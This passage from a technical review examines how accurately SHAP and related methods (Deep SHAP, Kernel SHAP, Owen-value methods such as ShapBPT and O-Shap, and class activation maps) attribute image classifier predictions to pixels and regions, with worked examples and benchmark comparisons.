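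The correlations between each method's map and the true one were roughly:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with a flat first layer | 0.7 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

The composite rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats convolution layers and dense layers differently. Deep SHAP shared third place with two gradient-based methods. At a correlation of 0.55, the true map accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the estimated map.

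These figures come from a few examples. Mamalakis and colleagues say they found a similar ranking when they calculated the correlations over many images, but they don't show those results. The last method scores low because it gives all the frames the same sign. In one example, with 270 pixels in square frames and 180 in a circular one, a map that found every frame perfectly but gave them all the same sign would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the truth.

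The reason Deep SHAP lost points is harder to identify, because the true map may differ from the network's exact Shapley map. Exact Shapley values depend on how the network responds to images unlike any it saw in training. For example, a coalition that keeps a third of a circle's pixels leaves scattered dots that belong to neither shape. Mamalakis and colleagues also note that Deep SHAP uses the variation in the training images as its reference, while the true map assumes a blank reference. The score of 0.5 to 0.6 therefore reflects both the error of the rescale rule and differences in what the two maps measure.

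Their second experiment favoured Deep SHAP more clearly. They repeated the test by Kindermans and colleagues, subtracting 1 from every pixel without changing the predictions. Deep SHAP's map barely changed, because its baselines shifted along with the images. Integrated Gradients and most of the LRP rules, including the composite rule that had come first, now gave zero to the bodies of the frames. These methods assign zero to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever that value represents.

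Mamalakis and colleagues also applied the methods to a deeper network that counted atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in climate simulations. The gradient-based maps were too noisy to read, while Deep SHAP and the composite LRP rule highlighted wind patterns near the rivers that experts had marked. The network was right only 62% of the time and the true attributions are unknown, so these clearer maps are not necessarily correct.

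### Networks that really are sums

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, chose models with a more clear-cut answer. Each model is a sum of terms, and each term uses only a few of the features:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$. The true contribution of that set is simply the value of the term.

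For images, Carmichael and Scheirer shrank MNIST digits to 12 × 10 pixels and trained a convolutional network to recognise 0, 1, 5 and 8. Its filters covered two pixels at a time and never overlapped, so each class score was a sum of 60 terms, each depending on two pixels. SHAP doesn't give a joint attribution for two pixels, so they added the two separate attributions and compared the total with the corresponding term. They also corrected for the baseline, because SHAP measures each contribution relative to an average.

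This design tests the estimator more directly than the circles and squares do. Each term affects only its own two pixels, so by linearity and efficiency, their exact Shapley values add up to the term minus its average over the baselines. If the correction uses the same baselines, exact interventional SHAP would get a perfect score. However, the design can't reveal errors in how an estimator divides credit between the two pixels.

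"SHAP" in this study always means Kernel SHAP. The scores are cosine distances, or 1 minus the cosine similarity, so lower is better:

| Method | Distance on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.049 |
| SHAPR | 0.175 |
| LIME | 0.253 |
| MAPLE | 0.318 |
| Partial dependence | 0.660 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP with conditional baselines, MAPLE fits local linear models using decision trees, and partial dependence averages the output over the other features. Kernel SHAP performed best by a wide margin, but its distance from the known answers was at least 16 times larger on images than on the three tabular datasets, where it was at most 0.003. In its worst digit map, some contributions were too large and some had the wrong sign.

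SHAPR ranks lower on MNIST partly because its conditional baselines credit a pixel for the information it carries about its neighbours, which the true contributions here don't include. Carmichael and Scheirer also tested 2,000 artificial formulas, and SHAPR did much worse than Kernel SHAP on those with interactions. The difference in definition can't explain that result, because they drew the features for these formulas independently.

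The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features. Kernel SHAP was the most accurate method overall, but all the methods became less accurate as the number of features and the number and size of interactions increased. The averages can mislead because the methods often failed to produce any explanation. Kernel SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, while SHAPR explained 40% and LIME 39%. LIME appeared to improve with more features only because it failed to explain the harder formulas.

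One of Kernel SHAP's failures shows that coalition sampling isn't the only source of error. For the formula

$$x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1}$$

the average distance was 0.49. Only two features matter here, so a program can easily evaluate every coalition. The likelier culprit is the average over baselines. Carmichael and Scheirer replaced the full dataset with 100 representative points, and the logarithm and the fraction change so fast near zero that 100 points may give a poor average.

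They conclude that additive explainers do not reliably explain even additive models, and should not be expected to do better on ordinary networks, which contain more and larger interactions. The trend in their results supports this. But they left most settings at their defaults, and more samples would probably have reduced Kernel SHAP's error on the digits. They did switch off the penalty on nonzero attributions, which would have removed far too many features if left on.

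The two studies used different networks, known answers and competing methods, so Kernel SHAP's first place in one and Deep SHAP's third place in the other don't show that Kernel SHAP is the better estimator. Neither study included Gradient SHAP.

### More recent evaluations

Kernel SHAP is still too slow for some comparisons. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Tan proposed hiding random parts of an image and recording how much the prediction and the explanation change. If the explanation method is good, the parts that affect one should also affect the other. Tan used 1,000 images with 5,000 random masks each, or 5 million explanations per method, and left out methods such as LIME that need many evaluations per explanation. At 2,000 evaluations per explanation, Kernel SHAP would have needed 10 billion evaluations, which would take about four months at 1,000 images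 per second.

The test did include DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, the methods most similar to Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT had the highest consistency of six methods, but its average correlation was only 0.35. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, DeepLIFT was among the weaker methods and Integrated Gradients was among the stronger ones. The test has no true map for comparison, so its scores don't measure how far either method is from the Shapley values. The 2026 studies of watermarks and malaria parasites described earlier, which used gradient-based versions of SHAP, have the same limitation.

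A direct test would be feasible for small images. With a black baseline, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so a digit with 20 bright pixels has only $2^{20}$ (about a million) distinct coalitions to evaluate. At 1,000 images per second, computing its exact Shapley values would take about 17 minutes, even for a network with many layers. Comparing all three estimators with the exact values on a few hundred such digits would separate their errors from disagreements about what the true map should be.

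### Would a better map help engineers?

Some researchers doubt that more accurate attribution maps would be worth the effort, arguing that such maps have rarely helped engineers find or fix faults. This objection applies even to exact Shapley values. A map describes what mattered in one image, and an engineer could often learn the same thing by running the network on varied test images and noting which features go with which mistakes. Neither approach reveals much about images unlike those tested, where surprises are most likely.

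The best argument for using SHAP maps despite their errors is that they can show an engineer where to look. Without a map, finding the ten-pixel watermark in the example from Bilodeau and colleagues takes about 20,000 evaluations, whereas producing a Deep SHAP map takes roughly one backward pass per baseline. If the map highlights a suspicious corner, the engineer can replace that corner with plausible background and see whether the prediction changes. The map can be quite inaccurate and still save time, because the replacement tests whether the corner matters.

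In at least one encouraging precedent, though with text rather than images, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people which words most influenced a language classifier, which helped them find small edits that fooled it. The work took a lot of human effort and only explored inputs close to existing examples. A fair trial for images would give one group of engineers the maps and another group only the test images and the network's outputs, then count how many planted faults each group finds in the same time.

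## Using regions instead of pixels

Many applications of SHAP to photographs use regions as players instead of single pixels. Similarly, an engineer testing whether a corner of a photograph affects the classification would replace the whole corner rather than one pixel.

A single pixel is hard to interpret without its neighbours, since a brown one could belong to a dog, a fence or a muddy path. Those neighbours also carry nearly the same information, so removing one pixel barely changes the output. Most estimators can't handle as many pixels as a photograph has. A region the size of an ear has a recognisable shape, and removing it can change the prediction. A photograph contains only a few dozen regions of that size. Removing whole regions also creates fewer false edges than removing scattered pixels.

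### Grids and superpixels

The simplest regions are the squares of a fixed grid. A 4 × 4 grid gives 16 players and 65,536 coalitions, so a computer that classifies 1,000 images per second can find the exact Shapley values in about a minute. But the grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so one square may contain half an ear and some sky, and the map can't show which of them mattered.

Superpixels are irregular patches of similar colour. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position, and its compactness setting controls how much position counts. Czarnecki and colleagues used SLIC with a compactness of 20 to divide their bear photograph into 247 regions. These regions still form about $10^{74}$ coalitions, so the researchers had to sample them.

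If a superpixel contains both a dog's ear and part of a brown fence, further computation cannot separate them. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) criticise LIME for this because it fixes its regions before gathering any information about the network. They prefer a method that starts with large regions and divides the important ones. Such a method needs a rule for sharing a region's credit among its parts.

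### The Owen value

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed such a rule for players who belong to groups. The Owen value shares credit between the groups first, and then within each group. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal contributions, but only over the orders in which the members of each group join one after another.

Suppose there are $m$ groups, and player $i$ belongs to group $G_k$, which has $g$ members. Let $H$ be a set of other groups, and let $Q_H$ contain all of their members. Then

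$$\phi_i = \sum_{H}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\big]$$

The first fraction is the chance that exactly the groups in $H$ arrive before $G_k$. The second is the chance that, within the group, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For 100 pixels in ten groups of ten, this sum has 262,144 terms for each pixel, while the Shapley formula has about $6\times10^{29}$.

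Grouping pixels into regions can change the SHAP explanation. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if three particular pixels are all bright and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is black. Whatever order the pixels are added in, the last of the three gets all the credit for that order.

| Groups | Permitted orders | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 123, 213, 312, 321 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
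| {1} and {2, 3} | 123, 132, 231, 321 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Pixel 1's share doubles from 1/4 to 1/2 when the boundary moves from one side of pixel 2 to the other. The network, the image and the baseline are the same in every row. The calculations are exact, and the values in each row add up to 1.

Grouping changes only how interactions among three or more pixels are divided, so this is the smallest kind of example in which it matters. If the network adds up a separate term for each pixel, each pixel contributes the same amount in every order, so leaving out some orders has no effect. If only two pixels interact, each comes last in half of the permitted orders, whatever the groups are, so they still split the interaction evenly.

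Fulop (2024) concludes in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that values computed with nested groups closely approximate Shapley values. This would be expected for models dominated by separate effects and pairwise interactions. It is less safe to assume for convolutional networks, where even a 3 × 3 filter covers nine pixels and the ReLU after it can make them all interact.

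### What grouping does for duplicates

Grouping also solves a problem with redundant features. The members of a group always receive, in total, what the group would get as a single player. In the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues, adding a copy of feature B reduced feature A's credit. If B and its copy form a group, A still gets its original 3, and the two copies get 2.5 each, which adds up to B's original 5. Likewise, if doubling an image's resolution turns each pixel into four copies, and each set of four forms a group, the four copies' shares add up to the original pixel's share.

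Fulop gives the example of a model that needs one particular feature and either of two interchangeable image features. The Shapley value assigns the two image features 1/3 of the credit in total, while the Owen value assigns them 1/2 if they form a group. Fulop finds the Owen value more intuitive here because the model needs both kinds of information.

But a bad grouping can distort the credit each pixel gets. In the detector with two copies of a pattern, each of the four bright pixels has a Shapley value of 1/4. If one pixel is put in its own group and the other three are grouped together, the lone pixel gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. The lone pixel adds nothing if it joins first, because it doesn't complete a copy, and nothing if it joins second, because the other three already contain one. Grouping the pixels by copy avoids this distortion, but the two copies still share one unit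 of credit.

### A tree of regions

Groups can contain smaller groups, as a dog contains a head and the head contains an ear. The permitted orders are then those in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its PartitionExplainer computes Owen values this way. Fulop notes that game theorists call the nested version the Winter value, but the papers on images call both versions Owen values.

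In the simplest tree, each region $T$ divides into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Let $Q$ be the set of pixels already present. Rashid and colleagues derive a short recursive formula for a pixel $i$ in $T_1$:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

The two terms cover the cases where $T_1$ arrives before $T_2$ and after it. When a region doesn't divide further, its pixels share the region's marginal contribution, $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$, equally. Starting with $Q$ empty and $T$ as the whole image gives the map.

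The shape of the tree can strongly affect the map. Suppose an output requires four pixels, and the tree separates pixel 4 first, then pixel 3, and finally pixels 1 and 2. Pixel 4 comes last in half of the permitted orders, so it gets 1/2. Pixel 3 gets 1/4, and pixels 1 and 2 get 1/8 each, even though the output depends equally on all four. A tree that first divides the four into two pairs gives each pixel 1/4.

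Dividing a region takes two evaluations of the network and leaves four smaller problems, because each half can be added before or after the other. Dividing every region down to depth $d$ therefore takes $\tfrac23(4^d-1)$ evaluations, or 42 for 8 regions and 682 for 32. Going down to single pixels in a 224 × 224 image would take about 1.7 billion, or 19 days at 1,000 images per second. The SHAP documentation describes this running time as quadratic in the number of features. This method is much faster than evaluating every coalition but still far too slow at the pixel level, so the software stops early and spreads each remaining region's credit evenly over its pixels.

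With a fixed tree and a fixed baseline, this calculation gives the same map every time, which is an advantage over Kernel SHAP. Stopping early still causes a systematic error, because a map made of 32 regions can't show where the evidence lies within each region.

For photographs, SHAP builds its tree from axis-aligned splits that halve each rectangle across its longer side, regardless of what the picture shows. A newer tool in the same library, described in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, accepts any nested grouping the user supplies. The computation it needs at each level grows as $2^K$, where $K$ is the number of parts a region divides into.

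### ShapBPT

Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure from image compression that follows the colours in the picture. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, until one region covers the whole image. The distance is

$$\text{colour}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

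where all three quantities refer to the merged region. To calculate $\text{colour}^2$, the algorithm takes the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, squares it, and adds up the three squares.

Suppose a merger would create a 10 × 10 square, and colour values run from 0 to 1. If each channel varies by 0.1 within the square, the distance is 0.03 × 100 × √40, or about 19. If the square straddles the outline of a dog and each channel varies by 0.5, the distance is about 474. The algorithm therefore tends to merge fur with fur and grass with grass long before it merges the dog with the grass. The area term makes small regions merge first, which keeps the tree roughly balanced.

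To see which terms matter, Rashid and colleagues left out one at a time when explaining 100 photographs. The best overlap between the map and the object fell by 4% without the perimeter term and by 24% without the colour term.

ShapBPT builds the tree from the pixels upwards, then uses it from the top down, starting with the whole image. It repeatedly divides the region with the highest total attribution until it reaches its limit of 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations. (The pseudocode in the appendix orders regions only by their weight in the formula, which would divide the whole image evenly.) Even division with 1,000 evaluations would reach only 32 regions, while the adaptive version can divide an important object finely and leave the background coarse. However, strong evidence for and against the class can cancel out within a region, leaving a total close to zero, so the algorithm is unlikely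 to divide it further.

### How ShapBPT performed

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven combinations of images and models:

| Images | Model | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 | An artificial linear model | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 | Swin transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet-S50 | ViT-Base 16 transformer | 593 |
| MS-COCO | YOLO11s object detector | 274 |
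| CelebA faces | Convolutional network | 106, 400 or 436 |
| MVTec hazelnuts | Convolutional system for finding defects | 280 |

The paper gives three different counts for the faces. ImageNet-S50 includes hand-drawn outlines of the objects, so Rashid and colleagues could compare each map with the object's actual shape.

Rashid and colleagues used two kinds of score. For insertion and deletion scores, they added pixels to a masked image, or removed them from the full one, in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the output changed. For overlap scores, they compared the highest-ranked pixels with the object's outline. If an object has 100 pixels and 60 of the top 100 pixels lie on it, the intersection is 60 and the union is 140, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.43. The IoU depends on how many top pixels one takes, so they reported both its best value and its average over all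 cut-offs.

ShapBPT ranked first or close to first on most measures, and it usually scored better than the SHAP library's rectangles with the same budget. The exceptions were for ResNet-50, where the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score but a worse deletion score, and Grad-CAM's overlap scores were similar to ShapBPT's. Rashid and colleagues report the scores mostly as charts and test them with analysis of variance, which shows that the methods' averages are not all equal, but not that ShapBPT is better than any particular alternative.

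The artificial linear model outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so its correct attributions are known. ShapBPT did better than the rectangles when both used 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations. But for a linear model, every tree leads to the same Owen values given enough evaluations. This experiment is therefore good evidence that a colour-based tree finds an object's outline with fewer evaluations. It can't show whether the tree divides interactions sensibly, because a linear model has none.

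The overlap scores for real networks are harder to interpret because, as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, a network may not use the whole object. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow and gets a low overlap score, while a method that tends to outline objects gets a higher one. Rashid and colleagues argue that this introduces no bias because every method faces the same conditions, but those conditions can favour methods that outline objects. For the Swin transformer, every method except ShapBPT gave considerable importance to the background, which Rashid and colleagues treat as confusion. Some of it could be a correct account of what the transformer uses, although ShapBPT also had better insertion and deletion scores there.

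In a small user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four unlabelled maps for four photographs, from most to least helpful:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

Only the gap between ShapBPT and the rectangles is clearly significant (p < 0.001). The gaps with Grad-CAM (p = 0.08) and LIME (p = 0.09) are not. The students said they liked the crisp shapes, which is a reason to prefer the map as a picture but not evidence that it describes the network accurately.

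### O-Shap

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also uses Owen values with regions taken from the image. But it makes the stronger claim that two of the Shapley axioms, symmetry and dummy, are unsuited to images.

Their objection to symmetry is that a pixel's effect depends on its position and neighbours, so two pixels almost never make the same contribution to every coalition. This is probably true of real photographs, but it shows only that the axiom rarely applies, not that it gives a wrong answer when it does.

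Their objection to the dummy axiom, that it would give zero to every pixel in a patch the network needs, is wrong. They argue that a filter's output may stay the same when one pixel disappears, because its neighbours make up for it. But a pixel is a dummy only if it adds nothing to *any* coalition. If that were true of every pixel in the patch, one could add the whole patch pixel by pixel without ever changing the output, so the network wouldn't need the patch.

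Zhou and colleagues replace the two axioms with group versions and say that these, together with efficiency and linearity, determine the Owen value. But as they state the group axioms, the Owen value satisfies neither:

- Group symmetry compares two pixels in a group using only coalitions from within that group. Suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {3}, and the output is 1 if pixels 1 and 3 are both present. Pixels 1 and 2 each output 0 alone, so the axiom requires equal attributions, but their Owen values are 1/2 and 0.
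- Group dummy gives zero to every pixel in a group that adds nothing as a whole. Suppose a single group has two pixels, and the output is 1 with only pixel 1 and 0 otherwise. The complete group adds nothing, but the Owen values are 1/2 and −1/2.

For a fixed grouping, the Owen value keeps efficiency, linearity and the ordinary dummy axiom. It also keeps SHAP's consistency property, because it averages over the same player orders for both models. Only symmetry becomes weaker. As Fulop explains, it now applies to interchangeable players within the same group, and to the totals of interchangeable groups within the same larger group. This is why the three interchangeable pixels could get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

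### Grouping by the network's scores

In addition to smooth colours, Zhou and colleagues require a segmentation to have the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property, which means that if the network assigns a region to a category, it must also assign every larger region that contains it to that category. For example, if the network classifies a dog's face as "dog", it must also classify the head and the whole animal as "dog". They note that rectangles can violate this property by combining the face with a lot of clutter.

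The O-Shap algorithm first uses the Canny edge detector, which smooths the image and marks sharp changes in brightness. The areas enclosed by edges become the starting regions. O-Shap then runs the network on each region by itself, with everything else replaced by an average colour, and merges neighbouring regions whose scores are similar. The merging usually takes four or five levels and produces a tree, on which O-Shap computes Owen values.

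Zhou and colleagues claim to prove that these trees satisfy the $\mathcal{T}$-property, but their proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. This assumption is false for convolutional networks. In the three-pixel detector above, for example, each pixel scores 0 alone, but all three together score 1.

No method of segmentation can guarantee the property. The largest region is always the whole image, so the network would have to assign the image to every category that it assigns to any of the regions. A photograph of a large dog and a small cat breaks this rule if the network classifies the photograph as "dog" and the cat's region as "cat". The blank white image from the edge-detector example also breaks it, because pixel 2 scores 1 on its own but the whole image scores 0.

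Letting the network's scores shape the tree also undermines the axioms, because two models can then have different trees for the same image. For example, if the three-pixel detector gives each pixel a score of 0 on its own, and the algorithm breaks the tie by merging pixels 1 and 2, pixel 3 gets 1/2. If the model is changed to add 5 to its output whenever pixel 1 is present, pixel 1 scores 5 on its own, so the algorithm merges pixels 2 and 3 instead, and pixel 3's share falls to 1/4. This violates both linearity and SHAP's consistency property, since pixel 3 contributes as much to every coalition as before.

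On ImageNet-S50 with a ResNet-50, O-Shap had the best results on four of five measures. For SHAP, O-Shap and h-SHAP, an earlier method that divides images into nested rectangles, they were:

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Attribution falling on the target | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
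| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |

The gain in IoU is substantial, but three of the other differences are small, and SHAP does much better on bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues list a fourth kind of test, which measures how altering the highlighted pixels changes predictions, but they give no results for it. The most direct test of their segmentation compares O-Shap with rectangles from the SHAP library and with SLIC regions, but they show this comparison only in pictures.

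Zhou and colleagues' claims about speed also need some care. They say that the computation O-Shap needs grows roughly with the square or the cube of the number of pixels. For a 224 × 224 image and five levels of equal size, their formula gives about $10^{13}$ evaluations, which would take 400 years at 1,000 images per second. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.7 for SHAP, so the version they ran must stop at regions or take some other shortcut. When the images grew from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256, SHAP's time rose 2.6-fold and O-Shap's rose tenfold, although the paper describes SHAP's growth as exponential and O-Shap's as much slower.

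### Colour, scores or a segmentation model

Neither group tested the other's method, and their published numbers aren't comparable. Both used ResNet-50 and ImageNet-S50, but Rashid and colleagues used a ready-made network, while Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their own. The two groups also used different measures. Rashid and colleagues left out h-SHAP, saying it handles only yes-or-no outputs.

Zhou and colleagues criticise SLIC because grouping pixels by colour and closeness can join unrelated things. The same criticism applies to ShapBPT, which may merge a white dog with the snow around it before merging the dog's own parts with each other. O-Shap's edge detector would also have trouble with this picture because there is little contrast along the dog's outline. O-Shap's use of network scores could help in later mergers, but many small regions probably score close to zero when shown alone,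 so tiny differences would decide which ones merge.

A more obvious source of meaningful regions is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects of almost any kind. Rashid and colleagues explain that its output doesn't fit the Owen formula, which needs regions that don't overlap and that divide into smaller ones. SAM's masks can overlap, and it doesn't record which mask belongs inside which. An existing method, Explain Any Concept, computes Shapley values for SAM's masks directly, but it can't recover details the masks miss. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, which removes the overlaps, and then merging neighbouring regions into a tree. They haven't tried this yet.

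### Do the regions move with the object?

The earlier proof that exact Shapley maps shift with the image relies on weighting all pixel orderings equally. The Owen value excludes some orderings, so the proof applies to it only if the pixel groups also shift with the image.

Fixed rectangles don't preserve equivariance. For example, suppose a ring of four pixels has the fixed groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a detector needs three bright pixels in a row. For the image 1, 1, 1, 0, the bright pixels get attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. After a shift by one pixel, the image is 0, 1, 1, 1, and the bright pixels get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The cosine similarity between the aligned maps is only 0.83, even though the detector's output is the same, the baseline is a single colour, and the attributions are exact. Switching from pixels to the SHAP library's rectangles can therefore lose equivariance that the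 exact Shapley values would have had.

ShapBPT merges regions using a distance that depends on colour, area and perimeter but not on position. If the image is shifted and wraps around at the edges, the tree of regions and an invariant network's exact Owen values shift with it, unless ties between equal distances are broken differently. In an ordinary photograph, the mergers near the edges can change as parts of the scene enter or leave the frame. SLIC regions follow objects less reliably because the algorithm usually starts its clusters from a regular grid. O-Shap's regions move with the object if the network is exactly invariant, but if it is only nearly invariant, small changes in its scores can lead to different mergers.

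The drawback of an image-based tree is that it can change abruptly after a small change to the image. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness 0.70, 0.80 and 0.91, and a detector outputs 1 if all three are above 0.5. Pixels 1 and 2 differ by less than pixels 2 and 3, so ShapBPT merges them first and gives pixel 1 an attribution of 1/4. If noise lowers the third value to 0.89, pixels 2 and 3 merge first, and pixel 1 gets 1/2. The detector responds to every coalition as before, and the Shapley values are 1/3 each for both images. A fixed grid would also stay the same. Lin and colleagues' guarantee that exact Shapley values change slowly when the image does therefore doesn't extend to a tree that depends on the image.

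| Tree | Moves with the object | Stays the same under slight noise | Stays the same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP library's rectangles | No | Yes | Yes |
| ShapBPT | Mostly | Not always | Yes |
| O-Shap | If the network is invariant | Not always | Not always |

The table describes only the trees. When the number of model evaluations is limited, the choice of which regions to divide also depends on the network, so retraining can change the maps' level of detail even if the tree stays the same.

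Neither study compares maps before and after a shift, slight noise or retraining, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown. Testing this would be easy for ShapBPT. According to ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*, the software can switch to axis-aligned splits, so one could explain the same shifted images with both kinds of tree and compare the equivariance scores. Adding a third condition that shifts the original tree along with the image would show how much of any change comes from rebuilding the tree.

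### Localisation is not stability

On their conference poster, Rashid and colleagues describe ShapBPT's explanations as "more stable" and also write that the result strongly depends on the choice of tree. Neither their scores nor those of Zhou and colleagues measure stability, because that would require comparing at least two maps. An overlap score compares one map with an outline, and an insertion or deletion score compares one map with the network's outputs.

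A high overlap score doesn't imply stability either. Suppose a dog consists of four equal regions. One network's map ranks them head, chest, legs, tail, and after retraining the new map ranks them tail, legs, chest, head. If both maps rank every part of the dog above the background, both have a perfect best IoU and the same average IoU, even though the most important part in one map is the least important in the other.

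## Layers and networks where the sum is exact

Using regions instead of pixels as players reduces the number of players, but regions still interact, so their joint effects have to be divided among them. In some networks, the players can be chosen so that they do not interact. The output is then a constant plus one fixed term for each player, and each term is that player's Shapley value. These values can be found without sampling coalitions, and adding the constant to the terms for any coalition gives the network's output for that coalition.

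Many common classifiers contain such players one step before the output.

### Why class activation maps are exact

ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet all end in the same way. The last convolutional block produces a stack of feature maps, one for each channel. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a linear layer adds up the means using one weight per channel for each class. Let $A_k[p]$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, $d$ the number of positions, $w_k$ the class's weight for the channel and $b$ a constant. The raw score for the class is

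$$y = b+\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_p A_k[p]\right) = b+\sum_p\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k w_k A_k[p]\right)$$

The second form only changes the order of the two sums. If each position is a player, and removing it means setting all its channels to zero, then

$$v(S) = b+\sum_{p\in S} m_p \qquad\text{with}\qquad m_p=\frac{1}{d}\sum_k w_k A_k[p]$$

Position $p$ adds $m_p$ to any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is exactly $m_p$.

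Suppose a small network has four positions and two channels, one for ears and one for fur. The score for "dog" has weight 2 on ears, weight 1 on fur and a constant of 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear channel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur channel | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Removing either the ear position or two fur positions lowers it to 4, as the Shapley values predict.

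Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced the map $\sum_k w_k A_k[p]$ as class activation mapping (CAM) in 2016, a year before SHAP. They used it to locate objects with networks trained only on class labels. CAM is $d$ times the Shapley value at every position, and the factor doesn't change the picture. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) states this connection as a corollary of a more general result. The connection holds for the raw score and for the layer immediately before the pooling.

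The choice of baseline also matters less here than it does for pixels. If a removed position gets some other fixed value $r_k$ in each channel, every Shapley value falls by the same amount, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k w_k r_k$, so the ranking of the positions stays the same. Switching a pixel baseline from black to white can reverse the ranking of pixels.

Software often discards some of this information when it draws the map. Grad-CAM, the gradient-based version of CAM, sets negative values to zero, so evidence against the class disappears and the remaining values no longer add up to the score. Most tools also rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so two pictures can look equally red even if one has ten times as much evidence for the class.

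### What breaks the sum

Global max pooling keeps only the largest value across positions, so the credit each position gets depends on the values at the others, as it did for the two copies of a pattern in the hand-worked detector. In the dog example, the three fur positions would share a single credit of 4.

Further nonlinear layers also break the sum. Suppose another layer turns the score $y$ into $\max(0, y-4)$. The output is 2 for the full feature map, but removing the ear reduces it to 0, even though the three fur positions are still there. The network that Crabbé and van der Schaar built for their shift test had three dense layers after global average pooling. Its output was invariant to shifts but was not in general a sum over positions.

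A score can be an exact sum over positions and still change when the image shifts. For example, a network that flattens its feature maps and applies a single linear layer has a separate weight $w_k[p]$ for each channel $k$ and position $p$, so position $p$ contributes $\sum_k w_k[p]A_k[p]$ to the score. The standard CAM formula doesn't apply here because it has only one weight per channel.

The sum is also no longer exact after softmax, but subtracting the CAM for "cat" from the CAM for "dog" still exactly explains the difference between the two raw scores.

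### LIFT-CAM: channels as players

Several methods extend CAM to networks with more complicated final layers. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) proposes one called LIFT-CAM. It treats each channel as a player, removes a channel by setting its feature map to zero, and uses the raw class score as the value function. LIFT-CAM estimates each channel's Shapley value $\alpha_k$ in one backward pass using DeepLIFT's rescale rule. It then draws the map $\sum_k \alpha_k A_k[p]$, leaving out negative values.

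The estimates are exact if the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in a ResNet. But exact channel values do not produce an exact map of the positions. With global average pooling and a linear output, the Shapley value of channel $k$ is $w_k$ times its mean activation. Multiplying this value by the feature map to get a map of the positions counts the activation twice.

In the dog example, the ear channel gets 2 × 1 = 2 and the fur channel gets 1 × 3 = 3. These values are correct and add up to 5, the difference between the full score and the constant. The LIFT-CAM map is 2 × 4 = 8 at the ear position and 3 × 4 = 12 at each fur position. It ranks fur above the ear, although removing the ear lowers the score by twice as much as removing a fur position. Plain CAM ranks them correctly with less computation.

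Jung and Oh's main tests used VGG16, an older convolutional network with several dense layers after its feature maps, where neither method is exact. For reference values, they sampled 10,000 random orders of the channels. They then compared the coefficients that each method gives the channels, using 500 images from each of three datasets:

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
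| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
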